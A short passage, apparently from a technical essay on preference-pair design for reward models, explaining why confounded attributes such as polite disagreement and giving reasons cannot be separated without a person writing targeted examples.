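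Adding a feature for giving reasons exposes a new null direction, and a pair that differs only in that feature would remove it. But someone has to think of the feature first, because the row-space test can't identify an attribute that is missing from φ.

A network's last layer partly avoids this problem, because it can represent attributes that nobody has named. The design method of Han and colleagues could select pairs that differ along a direction in that layer even if nobody knows what the direction means. But it can choose only among existing responses. If every candidate that disagrees politely also gives reasons, no selection rule can separate polite disagreement from giving reasons, and a person has to notice the pattern and write a polite disagreement without reasons.
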